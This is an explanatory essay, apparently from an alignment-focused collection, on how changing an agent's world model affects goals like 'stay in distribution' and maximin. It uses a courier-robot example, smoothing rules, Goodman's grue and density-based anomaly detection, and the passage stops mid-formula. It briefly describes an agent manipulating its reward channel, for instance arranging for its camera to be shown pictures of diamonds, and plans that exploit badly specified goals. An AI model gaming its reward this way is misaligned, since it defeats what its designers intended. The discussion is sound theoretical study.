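# How re-describing an agent's states changes what counts as familiar and what counts as the worst case

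## Two goals that seem not to depend on how the world is described

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose between acts when it does not know which state the world is in. To apply any rule of choice, the agent needs a set of states that it distinguishes and beliefs about how those states arise and follow one another. Together these make up its world model, which much of the literature on artificial agents calls an ontology. No agent distinguishes everything. For example, a weather record with three headings, dry, rain and ice, puts both a drizzle and a cloudburst under rain, so an agent that relies on the record treats the two as one state. In probability theory, the three headings form a partition, a division of the possibilities into non-overlapping classes called cells.

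The same possibilities can be partitioned into states in many ways, and agents change their partitions as they learn. Such a change can leave a goal with nothing to apply to, as when an agent with a goal about atoms adopts a model without atoms. Staying close to past experience and doing as well as possible in the worst case seem like safer goals, because neither mentions any particular kind of thing. But both may still depend on the model, because an agent judges closeness and badness over states, and changing the model changes the states.

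### How a change of model can leave a goal undefined

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. When an agent upgrades or replaces its world model, its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature in its model depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function, the rule that gives each state a number for how good it is, does too. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and the model may not refer to them at all, so the agent still has its utility function but lacks the input to calculate it.

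De Blanc's repair applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the action and the previous state determine the probabilities of the current state, which alone determines the probabilities of the observation. The agent's old goal is a function U that assigns a number to each state of the old model. To apply U to the new model, de Blanc uses a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model, translated through the two maps, predicts the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible. He measures the inaccuracy by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

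De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places. The agent can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times. In the best result, φ matched each new end with the corresponding old end and split the new middle place almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner places. The right end of the longer corridor therefore received a utility of 1 and every other place received 0, which is what most people would have wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end and both models share that observation.

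Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment (the study of how to make artificial agents pursue the aims their designers intended), works through a harder case, in which a program is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they let the program consider only universes built from classical atoms. When evidence of nuclear physics comes in, the program cannot adopt the correct hypothesis because it is not among those the program can consider. The simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer, itself built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the program's camera. The program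 then tries to produce diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation.

The common-sense solution is for the program to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and continue pursuing its goal. Arbital's article calls this step utility rebinding and lists it as an open problem. A program that knows about neutrons can tell ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. Even if the rebinding succeeds, the old goal doesn't specify whether both count.

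Designers could avoid all of this by defining the goal over the agent's percepts, the inputs it receives, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however the agent revises its model of the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises the values in a reward channel, does this. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. In Arbital's example, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds will arrange for something to show its camera pictures of diamonds. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore has the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. The drawback is that designers must write the goal before the model exists, as a set of specifications that the agent later has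 to match to structures in the model.

The problem also arises for agents whose designers never wrote down a list of states. *General agents need world models* derives algorithms for extracting a world model from a general agent. These algorithms recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the paper assumes.

### The argument that the two goals escape

The first goal, "stay in distribution", tells the agent to prefer acts that keep it in states close to past experience. A probability distribution, called the reference distribution, represents that experience. A state is in distribution if the reference distribution makes it likely enough, or if it is close enough to states that the reference distribution makes likely. In machine learning, the training data serves as the reference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines *out-of-distribution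 robustness* in supervised learning as good test performance on data from a distribution other than the training distribution.

An agent that wants to do as well as possible in the worst case follows the maximin rule, which selects the act whose lowest payoff in any state is highest. If u(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s, the agent picks the a that maximises the minimum of u(a, s) over all s. Between an act that pays 3 or 9 and an act that pays 5 or 6, the agent picks the second. The rule uses no probabilities, so a payoff of 3 counts just as much when the state that produces it is very rare.

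The following argument that these goals survive a change of world model is a reconstruction, not the thesis of any one author.

1. A goal fails under a change of world model when the objects it names vanish from the model.
2. "Stay in distribution" and "do best in the worst case" name no objects.
3. So both goals survive a change of world model.

The argument has some merit. The temperature goal and the diamond goal both failed because their definitions relied on nouns that may have no counterpart in a new world model. The two general goals are defined with variables instead, and every world model, classical or quantum, has states that can fill them. Whatever the agent comes to believe about physics, it can still ask which of its states are likely under the reference distribution and which payoff is the lowest.

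Proposals for safer agents already rely on clauses of this kind. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post about catching plans that exploit a badly specified goal, recommends describing the desired outcome in many redundant ways, including how "normal" the plan should look under a probabilistic model of normal plans. Soft optimisers such as Jeremy Gillen's, which avoid extreme plans, use a similar notion. For a robot that fetches coffee, the post's checks include whether the robot uses the kettle in the kitchen and whether the building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal bounds. A world model without kettles is much easier to imagine than one in which nothing is normal. However, the post does not claim that normality survives a change of model, and a footnote sets aside the stability of the world model.

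As it stands, the argument has a logical gap, because premise 1 gives one way for a goal to fail and the conclusion follows only if that is the only way. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people with nearly the same moral outlook, both of whom reject coercion. Both come to think of a mind as a collection of subagents, and must then decide whether it is coercion when one subagent puts heavy pressure on the others, for instance by inducing a strong feeling of guilt. One decides that only the coercion of other people matters and goes on forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that coercion inside a mind is bad as well, and weakens his moral subagent's control. Their values now differ, although both still have a concept of coercion, because the new model contains more things that might count as coercion. Carbon-14 raises the same difficulty for the diamond program.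 Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers both concepts that break down and concepts that become ambiguous.

Nor does a goal always fail because it names something. Temperature, the very quantity in de Blanc's example, turns out to be among the sturdier concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about some observable facts but may explain those facts by different hidden variables. Alice and Bob also agree on how to divide the observables into two parts, and each one's hidden variable fully accounts for the dependence between the parts. Under what conditions can Alice be certain that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob happens to use? The answer is that her variable must satisfy two conditions:

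- mediation: the two parts are statistically independent once one knows the value of the variable;
- redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

Mediation is already among the assumptions, so Alice has to add redundancy. She needs it because Bob can use either the first or the second part of the observables as his hidden variable. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each part on its own determines hers.

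The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Widely separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and given that temperature their microscopic states are independent. So an agent that replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model can still work out the temperature, provided that the new model makes the same predictions about the chunks and also explains the dependence between them. De Blanc's crisis is therefore a much smaller threat to a temperature goal written as "whatever distant parts of the gas have in common" than to one written as a formula about atoms. Many distributions have no such variable, and the interesting cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, though the theorem tolerates small errors. Even so, the theorem shows that a goal can name an object without breaking when the model changes. It relies on an agreed division of the observables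 into parts, so one choice of description stays fixed throughout.

Premise 2 also needs care, because the payoffs that maximin works on may be defined in terms of objects, even though maximin itself is not. An agent whose payoff is the number of parcels it delivers could face an ontological crisis over what counts as a parcel, however it treats the worst case. To give the argument its best chance, we can suppose that payoffs are sums of money and that each belongs to a fully specified possibility, so that no change of partition can alter it.

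Even after that concession, a larger difficulty is that both definitions range over all the agent's states. A cell must have a probability before it can count as familiar, and the maximin rule takes its minimum over whatever cells the model contains. Similarly, someone who resolves to live in a city's least crowded district may have to move when the council redraws the boundaries, even though the resolution names no district. Because the two goals name no particular things, the agent can apply them in every world model. But this does not guarantee that the agent will reach the same verdict in each model, as the argument requires.

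### Four changes of description

A rule is description-invariant when it gives the same verdict before and after a change of description. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies which changes are meant. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) raises the issue for models in general, asking when a model's answer stays the same although the number of its variables changes, and which changes are neutral. For sets of states, there are four kinds of change to distinguish, and a small example helps to separate them.

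A courier robot has logged 100 trips. On each trip it could take the hill road or the valley road, and the reward for each road depends on the weather.

| | Dry | Rain | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in the log | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Hill road pays | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Valley road pays | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A one-to-one re-description renames the states or changes the coordinates without adding or removing any distinction. The courier might number its three conditions instead of naming them, or record the air temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Each new state matches exactly one old state and vice versa, so de Blanc's bridge φ only reorders the list of states. He requires that any acceptable φ not depend on labels, and that it translate two models with the same structure into each other without loss.

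Coarse-graining merges cells, as when the courier's model combines rain and ice into a single state, "wet". The log then contains 60 dry trips and 40 wet ones, and the courier can no longer tell which wet mornings had ice. Translating between the two descriptions now takes more than renaming states, because φ has to divide "wet" between rain and ice. The proportions have to come from the agent's beliefs, for example from the counts of 36 and 4 in the older log, because the merge doesn't determine them.

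A refinement splits existing states without adding possibilities. Rain, for example, might become drizzle and downpour. Each new state lies wholly inside one old state, so φ maps it there with certainty, and the agent can copy the old payoffs across as a default. But the hill road's payoff of 8 in rain may turn out to be an average over drizzle and downpour, and someone may have to check the original records to learn how the 36 rainy trips divide.

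Expansion adds possibilities that no earlier cell contained. Suppose a landslide can block the hill road, but the courier's model had no place for landslides. Then φ has no correct value for the new state, and any old state assigned to it would be made up. The diamond program had this problem because the true universe was not on its list, and its designers had given it no way to add to the list. Whether a discovery counts as an expansion can depend on a detail of the old model. If the courier had kept a fourth cell for "anything else", that cell would have contained the landslide, and learning about it would have been a refinement of the cell.

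Changes of model outside textbooks often mix these kinds. De Blanc's corridor grew from four places to five, and the best φ divided the new middle place between two old ones. The change is therefore not a pure refinement, in which every new state goes to a single old state, although it can look like a split or an addition. The step from classical to quantum physics is even harder to classify.

A claim that maximin or familiarity "does not depend on the description" may therefore be true for one kind of change and false for another. The claim about renaming is the weakest of the four, since any rule that ignores labels satisfies it. Testing any of these claims also requires comparing the same things before and after the change. This is simple for maximin, because the acts remain the hill road and the valley road whichever model the courier uses. It is harder for familiarity, which applies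 to states, because the states themselves change. The fair test is whether one concrete morning counts as familiar under each description.

On an icy morning, the three-state model correctly classifies the roads as icy, and the coarser model correctly classifies them as wet. On 36 of the 40 wet trips in the log, conditions gave the hill road a payoff of 8 and the valley road a payoff of 4. On the other 4 trips, the hill road's payoff was 0 and the valley road's was 5. Merging the states does not determine which single payoff the coarser model should list under "wet" for either road.

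## Familiarity judged by counting earlier cases

The simplest way to judge whether a state is familiar is to count how often it has occurred. Suppose the courier treats a morning as familiar if its log of 100 trips contains at least ten in the same state. For the same icy morning and the same log, the result depends on how the courier's model describes states. If the model merges rain and ice, the courier finds 40 earlier trips under "wet" and treats the morning as familiar. With the three-state model, it finds 4 trips under "ice" and treats the morning as unfamiliar. If it also records the wind, the day of the week and the temperature to a tenth of a degree, it will probably find no earlier trip in the same state.

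Splitting cells can lower this morning's count but never raise it, because any trip that shares a small cell with this morning also shares every larger cell around it. For the same reason, merging cells can raise the count but never lower it. At the extremes, a model with a single state makes every morning familiar, and a model that gives each morning its own state makes every morning new. Renaming the states does not change the count. A possibility the model used to lack, such as the landslide, starts with a count of zero.

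Refining the states can also reverse their ranking if the courier drops the threshold and prefers whichever state has the higher count. In the three-state log, dry mornings are more familiar than icy ones, with 60 trips to 4. If the courier splits the dry mornings by temperature into 20 states with 3 trips each and keeps the icy mornings as one state, an icy morning becomes more familiar than any dry one, with 4 trips to 3.

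### How quickly the cells run out of cases

Even a modest amount of detail leaves almost every cell empty. Suppose the courier answers 20 yes/no questions about each morning, such as whether there is fog and whether the school is open. The answers can combine in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A hundred trips fill at most 100 of these cells, leaving more than 99.99% of them empty. If the answers are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, a new morning is equally likely to fall in any cell, so the chance that it matches a morning in the log is at most 100 in 1,048,576, or just under 1 in 10,000.

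Real features are rarely so evenly balanced, which makes matches more common. If each question has the same answer on 90% of mornings, still independently, the chance of an exact match with one of 100 logged trips rises to about 37%. Features that largely repeat one another, such as frost on the road and a temperature below zero, raise the chance further. But at 37%, most mornings still count as new, and 20 features are very few compared with the pixels of a camera image. Programs that explore by counting their visits to each state have the same problem when their states are images.

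### Smoothing and the number of cells

Statisticians often deal with empty cells by smoothing, which moves some probability from the cells with data to the cells without. The best-known version adds one imaginary observation to every cell before computing the frequencies. If *a* of the *n* earlier trips fell in a given cell, and the model has *K* cells, the next trip will fall there with probability (*a* + 1)/(*n* + *K*). Bernard's *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006) lists this as the Bayes–Laplace rule.

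After 100 trips, an unseen cell therefore gets a probability of 1/(100 + K), which depends on the number of cells, K. If the courier adds a fourth state for landslides, that state gets 1/104, or just under 1%, although the log contains no information about how often the hillside gives way. With 2^20 cells, each unseen cell gets less than one in a million, but together the unseen cells get nearly all the probability. Even if the 100 trips filled 100 different cells, the next trip would have a 99.98% chance of landing in a new one. If all 100 trips fell in the same cell, that cell would get 101/1,048,676, so the courier would expect the only state it had ever seen to occur again about once in 10,000 trips.

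Under add-one smoothing, the probability of a fixed class also depends on how the cases are divided into cells. For a class that contains J of the K cells, the rule gives (a + J)/(n + K). The courier's log has 4 icy trips in 100. If the courier divides ice into 1,000 kinds and leaves dry and rain whole, the chance of ice on the next trip is 1,004/1,102, or 91%. If it keeps ice whole and divides dry and rain into 1,000 kinds between them, the chance is 5/1,101, or less than half a percent. Bernard shows that when the number of cells can grow without limit, choices like these can give the class any probability between 0 and 1.

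Other smoothing rules add fewer imaginary observations. The Jeffreys rule adds half an observation per cell and has the same defect. The Perks rule adds 1/K per cell, so the total is always one, and the chance of ice stays between 4/101 and 5/101 however the courier divides the cells. Plain frequencies don't depend on K, but they give every unseen class a probability of zero, and after a single dry trip they would give dry weather a probability of 1.

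### Walley's bounds and what they cost

Walley's representation invariance principle, from *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), requires that inferences from data not depend on the categories used to describe the data and the future events of interest. His standard example is a closed bag of marbles. Someone drawing from it may be unable to list the possible colours in advance, so any list is partly arbitrary. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur illustrate the principle with an urn in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (2007). The probability that the next ball is red or green should be the same whether the categories are "red, green, blue, any other colour" or "red or green, blue, yellow, any other colour". They also give the principle an exact form, in which a bet that pays the same on all the merged categories should have the same value whether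 one merges them before or after making the inference.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies the principle. It fixes the total number of imaginary observations, s, instead of the number per cell. Any one way of sharing them out would favour some cells, so Walley considers every way at once and reports the lowest and highest probabilities that result. For a class that occurred a times in n observations, the lowest comes from giving the class none of the imaginary observations and the highest from giving it all of them. The bounds are

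a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s).

The bounds no longer depend on K, so they are the same whether the model has four states or a million. Merging two cells adds their counts and their shares of the imaginary observations, while the total s stays the same. Walley suggests a small s, such as 1 or 2. With s = 2, one red marble in six draws gives red a probability between 1/8 and 3/8 on the next draw. For the courier's log, the probability of ice is between 4/102 and 6/102, and the probability of any class that has never occurred, such as landslides, is between 0 and 2/102.

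Walley's model bounds the probability of a new category without taking into account how many categories have appeared so far. Suppose each of the 100 trips fell in a different one of the 2^20 cells. Most people would expect the next trip to fall in a new cell too, and if the features are fair and independent, they would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Yet with s = 2, the model gives all the unseen cells together a probability of at most 2/102, the same bound as if the 100 trips had all fallen in the same cell. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) lists this among the model's disadvantages.

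Changing s would not fix this insensitivity, because it follows from the principle itself. If we merge the 100 different cells in the log into one called "seen" and all the other cells into "unseen", the log reads "seen" 100 times. A rule that obeys the principle must give "unseen" the same probability before and after the merge, so that probability is the same whether the 100 entries were all different or all identical. Nobody would have drawn this boundary before the first trip, but the principle still applies to it.

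Coolen and Augustin give up the principle to learn from surprises. They picture each category as a single unbroken segment of a wheel, with the sizes and order of the segments unknown. Each trip is a spin, so 100 earlier trips leave 100 marks on the rim, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any of the gaps between neighbouring marks. A gap between two marks of the same category must belong to that category, but a gap between marks of different categories could contain a new one. If all 100 trips fell in one category, the probability of something new is between 0 and 1/100. If they fell in 100 different categories, it is between 0 and 1, a range wide enough to include the right answer.

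The courier's three-state log has three gaps where something new could lie, so the upper bound is 3/100. Merging rain and ice lowers it to 2/100. Coolen and Augustin accept that the bound depends on the categories, and argue that a more detailed record permits more detailed inferences but widens the bounds. That is reasonable for a statistician who has chosen a set of categories for a purpose, but less useful to an agent that hoped to judge novelty without choosing one. A theorem by Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller sets more general limits on inference that ignores representation.

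### Which class to count in

Walley's bounds don't settle how familiar this particular morning is to the courier. The bounds for "ice" stay the same however the courier divides the other weather, but the morning also belongs to other classes. Wet mornings have a probability between 40/102 and 42/102, icy mornings have a probability between 4/102 and 6/102, and icy mornings with fog and a closed school may never have occurred before. All of these bounds are correct, but they apply to different descriptions of the same morning.

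Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. To base the probability of a single case on frequencies, we must first choose a class in which to count, and every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A common recommendation is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases to be reliable, but the result depends on the minimum we set. If the minimum is 30, the courier should use "wet", and if it is 4, "ice". The recommendation also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the log had 20 Monday trips, none of them icy. An icy Monday would then belong to both the class of 4 icy trips and the class of 20 Monday trips, but the only class that takes both facts into account, icy Mondays, would be empty.

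Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" shows that the problem doesn't depend on how many cells there are or how large they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics*, an object is grue if people observe it before some time t and find it green, or if it is blue and they don't observe it before t. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Suppose a jeweller examined 100 emeralds before t and found them all green, which means they are also all grue. Someone then brings in a blue emerald first observed after t. It has no earlier cases if the jeweller sorts stones into green and blue, but it has 100 if the jeweller sorts them into grue and bleen.

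Crossing the two colours with the two periods gives four cells. The two divisions merge these cells into different pairs, so neither refines the other. If the jeweller keeps all four cells apart, every stone she first examines after t is new, whatever its colour. With s = 2, Walley's bounds still give the next emerald a probability of at least 100/102 of being green under one division and at least 100/102 of being grue under the other, although no stone first examined after t can be both. The model assumes that the order of the observations makes no difference, which cannot hold for both divisions once t has passed.

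The length of a definition, and whether it mentions a date, depend on the words one starts with. The usual definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which for them means grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. The date is therefore not enough reason to rule out "grue".

Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his much older essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", applies the point to prediction in general. He is certain that the future will resemble the past in some respect or other. Wherever the next point on a graph of measurements falls, some curve runs through it and all the earlier points, so a prediction has to specify which curve to continue. We cannot choose the curve by its similarity to the past, and Goodman suggests that our habits of prediction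 may instead set the standard of similarity.

### Why shared features do not settle it

Instead of requiring an exact match, the courier could treat a morning as familiar if most of its 20 features agree with those of some logged trip. If the features are fair and independent, a new morning has about a 2% chance of agreeing with at least one of 100 trips on 18 or more features, and about an 88% chance of agreeing with at least one on 15 or more. Empty cells matter less under this rule, because each trip also makes nearby cells familiar.

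However, the neighbourhoods depend on which 20 features the courier records. Suppose it keeps the first feature and replaces each of the other 19 with whether that feature matches the first. This re-description is one-to-one, so counts of exact matches don't change. But two mornings that used to differ only in the first feature now differ in all 20, and two mornings that used to differ in all 20 now agree on 19.

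If there is no reason to prefer one list of features over another, the courier might try to be impartial by counting every predicate, meaning every yes/no property that its model can express. Satosi Watanabe proved that, on this count, any two different things are equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof.

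To prove this, suppose the model has n atoms, the most specific descriptions possible in it, so that each object fits exactly one. Every predicate amounts to a set of atoms and is true of an object if the set includes that object's atom. There are 2^n such sets. Now take two objects with different atoms. A predicate is true of both if its set includes both atoms, and each of the remaining n − 2 atoms can be in the set or out of it. So the two objects share 2^(n−2) predicates, regardless of which objects they are.

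With dry, rain and ice as the atoms, n is 3 and any two kinds of weather share two predicates. Rain and ice share "rain or ice" and the trivial "dry, rain or ice". Dry and ice share "dry or ice" and the trivial one. By this count, merging rain with ice into "wet" is no better justified than merging dry with ice. Adding features doesn't change this, because 20 yes-or-no features give n = 1,048,576 and any two different atoms still share the same number of predicates. If familiarity means sharing many predicates with the mornings in the log, then all mornings that aren't exact repeats are equally familiar.

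### What natural predicates would have to supply

The obvious reply is to count only the more natural predicates, which would exclude "dry or ice" as a way mornings resemble each other and "grue" as a colour. Quine (1969) saw the difficulty with this kind of answer. Defining similarity by the number of shared properties leaves the unpromising task of settling what counts as a property.

Several attempts to do that job with logical rules fail. Blumson considers admitting a predicate only if something satisfies it, but this removes only predicates that were true of nothing, so every pair of objects shares as many predicates as before. If only the atoms are admitted, different objects share nothing. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations with "and", provided that something satisfies them, but rejected combinations with "or". However, "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both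 red and square". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that Armstrong's rules therefore leave each object with at most one property, so two different objects again share none.

Blumson proposes keeping all the predicates and weighting them. Each predicate has a degree of peculiarity between 0 and 1, and its weight is 1 minus that degree. If two predicates cannot both be true of the same thing, the predicate formed by joining them with "or" must have a degree of peculiarity at least as high as the sum of theirs. An "or" predicate then never outweighs its parts, but "red or orange" can still outweigh "yellow or purple". Weighting the predicates this way breaks the tie in Watanabe's theorem. But the condition allows many sets of weights, including some that favour "dry or ice" over "rain or ice".

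To use this reply, the courier needs actual weights before it meets the morning in question, since otherwise it could choose weights that make any morning familiar. It also needs a way to extend them to predicates that its present model cannot express, or the test will stop working the first time the model changes. David Lewis held that naturalness is objective, and he pointed to the short list of fundamental properties in physics, such as mass and charge. Blumson objects that everyday things don't usually resemble each other in those respects. An agent like de Blanc's has a further problem, because the list of fundamental properties changes when the agent moves from classical to quantum physics. Natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas, are a more promising candidate because agents with different models can agree on them.

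Goodman thought that a feature's importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander notices the luggage's shape and colour, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passenger cares about its owner and destination. The weather in the courier's table can also be grouped for different purposes. A meteorologist might put rain with ice, because both involve water. Someone planning a route would put rain with dry, because the hill road is better in both and the valley road is better only in ice. By the ten-trip test, an icy morning is familiar under the meteorologist's grouping, which gives it 40 earlier cases, and unfamiliar under the planner's, which gives it 4. If the courier's designers choose the planner's grouping, their familiarity test depends on the two roads' payoffs, so "stay close to past experience" is no longer independent of particular objects.

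## Familiarity judged by density, distance and divergence

Counting requires cells, and a quantity such as temperature isn't already divided into them. If the courier could measure the temperature exactly, no two mornings would have the same reading, and each reading would have a probability of zero. The courier could round its readings to whole degrees, but then it would be choosing cells again.

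The usual alternative is probability density, the amount of probability per unit of the measured quantity. If 6% of mornings have temperatures between −1 °C and 1 °C, the density near 0 °C is about 0.03 per degree. Under a density test, a state is familiar if its density is above a threshold, which designers often set so that the familiar region contains 95% of the probability. The test doesn't need cells, but it does need a scale, because density is defined per unit, in this case per degree.

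### Density depends on the coordinates

Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, because each Celsius degree covers 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. This is harmless if the threshold changes too, since the ranking of the states stays the same. But a re-description that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can change the ranking. Suppose f is a smooth one-to-one map from the old coordinate x to a new coordinate y = f(x). The new density is

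p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the slope of the map at x. A steep slope spreads states apart and lowers the density, and a shallow slope pushes them together and raises it. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It is the factor by which the map enlarges a small volume around x.

If a state x has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so the density is about 90 times as high at 0 as at 3. The same state can be described by y = Φ(x), where Φ is the normal cumulative function, which gives the proportion of cases below x. A school makes the same kind of change when it reports percentiles instead of marks. The change divides the density at each point by the slope of Φ there. That slope equals the original density, so every state now has a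 density of 1.

Another map reverses the ranking. Its slope at each x is the square of the normal density, so the new density is 1 divided by the old one. The density is now about 2.5 at the state that used to be 0 and 226 at the state that used to be 3, which is 90 times higher. The map squeezes the whole number line into an interval about 0.28 long and packs the rare states most tightly, but it keeps every pair of states distinct.

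### What a perfect density model cannot guarantee

Anomaly detection means flagging unusual inputs. Programs that flag images by their density have often missed images of a plainly different kind. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this problem remains even when the model's density is exactly right, though many researchers have blamed inaccurate density estimates.

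They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the verdict on an object should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change in how we record it. They defend this by analogy with classification. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone encrypts the file, and a perfect classifier for the original files can classify the encrypted ones perfectly if it decrypts them first. Whether an object is unusual should likewise depend on the object, not the file format.

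Density tests violate this principle about as badly as they could. For any scores that vary continuously across states and stay above some fixed positive number, Le Lan and Dinh construct a one-to-one map that makes each state's new density equal to its score. The map changes only the last coordinate, and its slope along that coordinate is the old density divided by the score. The new density is the old density divided by this slope, which equals the score. The map that reversed the ranking of 0 and 3 is the special case where the score is 1 divided by the old density.

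A more refined test, called typicality, has the same problem. In a bell curve with hundreds of variables, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell far from it. The typicality test therefore accepts states whose log density is close to the average log density. If we convert each variable in turn to its percentile given the earlier variables, every state has a density of 1 and so passes the test.

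Le Lan and Dinh show that with two or more variables, strange coordinates remain possible even if the data must follow a standard bell curve in them, as many learned representations aim to ensure. Their map works inside a small region that contains one ordinary state and one anomalous state. It first spreads the probability evenly over the region, then rotates the points around the midpoint between the two states. The rotation is a half-turn at the two states' distance from the midpoint and fades to nothing at the region's edge. After the map undoes the first step, the two states have swapped places, but the overall distribution is exactly the same.

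Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that designers rarely choose coordinates to mislead a density test. However, ordinary coordinates are still shaped by choices that have little to do with anomalies, since manufacturers tune cameras for particular purposes and software compresses or shrinks the images. They give an example with ordinary red, green and blue values. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. A viewer would find the white pixels unusual. But the black shades are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white pixels occupy, so white and black have about the same density, 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so the test flags only the grey.

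This verdict has some basis, because the grey pixels are rarer than the white ones. The viewer ignores the grey pixels because they look like another shade of black. Whether the test is wrong therefore depends on whether the grey belongs in the same cell as the black shades. This is the same kind of question as whether to merge rain with ice.

Density tests may still work well in some coordinates, but the result shows that we cannot tell which ones from the density alone. Someone could also reject the principle and argue that the default coordinates carry useful information about what matters. But that would be prior knowledge, which Le Lan and Dinh advise stating explicitly.

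### Distance to the nearest earlier case

An agent could avoid densities by measuring how far a new state is from the nearest one in its log. Suppose the courier records temperature and visibility, and its log contains a single trip, made at 2 °C with a visibility of 1 km. One new morning is colder, at −8 °C with the same visibility. Another is foggy, at 2 °C with a visibility of 0.1 km. If the courier measures visibility in kilometres, the cold morning is 10 units from the logged trip and the foggy one 0.9. If it uses metres, the cold morning is still 10 units away, but the foggy one is 900.

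Dividing each variable by its standard deviation in a longer log removes the dependence on units, but it corrects only for uniform stretching, and percentiles stretch the scale unevenly. For a standard normal variable, a state at 3 is one unit from a logged case at 2, and a state at 0 is one unit from a logged case at 1. After conversion to percentiles, the first gap is 0.021 and the second is 0.341, so the state in the tail looks about 16 times closer to its logged case than the state in the middle does.

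The agent could keep its old distances by translating states back into the old coordinates before measuring. Its judgments would then stay the same under any one-to-one re-description, but only because it chose one metric, or rule for measuring distance, in advance. The default metric, straight-line distance between raw inputs, is a poor candidate because, as Le Lan and Dinh note, it rarely tracks differences in meaning.

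### Why density ratios keep their value

Comparing two distributions over the same states avoids the problem. If r is the density of the reference distribution and p is the density of a new one, a one-to-one re-description divides both by the same Jacobian at each state, so the ratio p/r stays the same.

| Coordinate | Reference density at x = 3 | New density at x = 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | 0.0044 | 0.399 | 90 |
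| Percentile, Φ(x) | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Map with squared-density slope | 226 | 20,300 | 90 |

A ratio of 90 means that the plan makes states near 3 about 90 times as probable as they were before. This comparison suits an agent choosing between plans, because each plan comes with a predicted distribution of results. But a program judging one photograph of unknown origin has no second distribution to compare. Le Lan and Dinh say that its designers must supply one, a background distribution that represents their guess about how anomalies arise. A plain density test already contains such a guess, since it amounts to a ratio test with a uniform background. That guess depends on how states are described, because a background that is uniform when states are measured in degrees isn't uniform when they are measured in percentiles.

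*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes another kind of anomaly score, which uses the derivatives of the log density with respect to the model's parameters. The paper proves that the underlying metric doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized, although the score from its practical approximation is guaranteed to stay the same only when the network's layers are rescaled. The exact score also wouldn't change if the data's coordinates did, because the Jacobian term added to the log density doesn't contain the parameters and so disappears from the derivative. This works only if the agent translates its whole family of models along with the data, and a network retrained on the new coordinates would usually belong to a different family.

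To summarise the ratios in one number, statisticians use f-divergences. If P is the new distribution and R the reference, an f-divergence has the form

D(P‖R) = Σ R(s) f(P(s)/R(s)),

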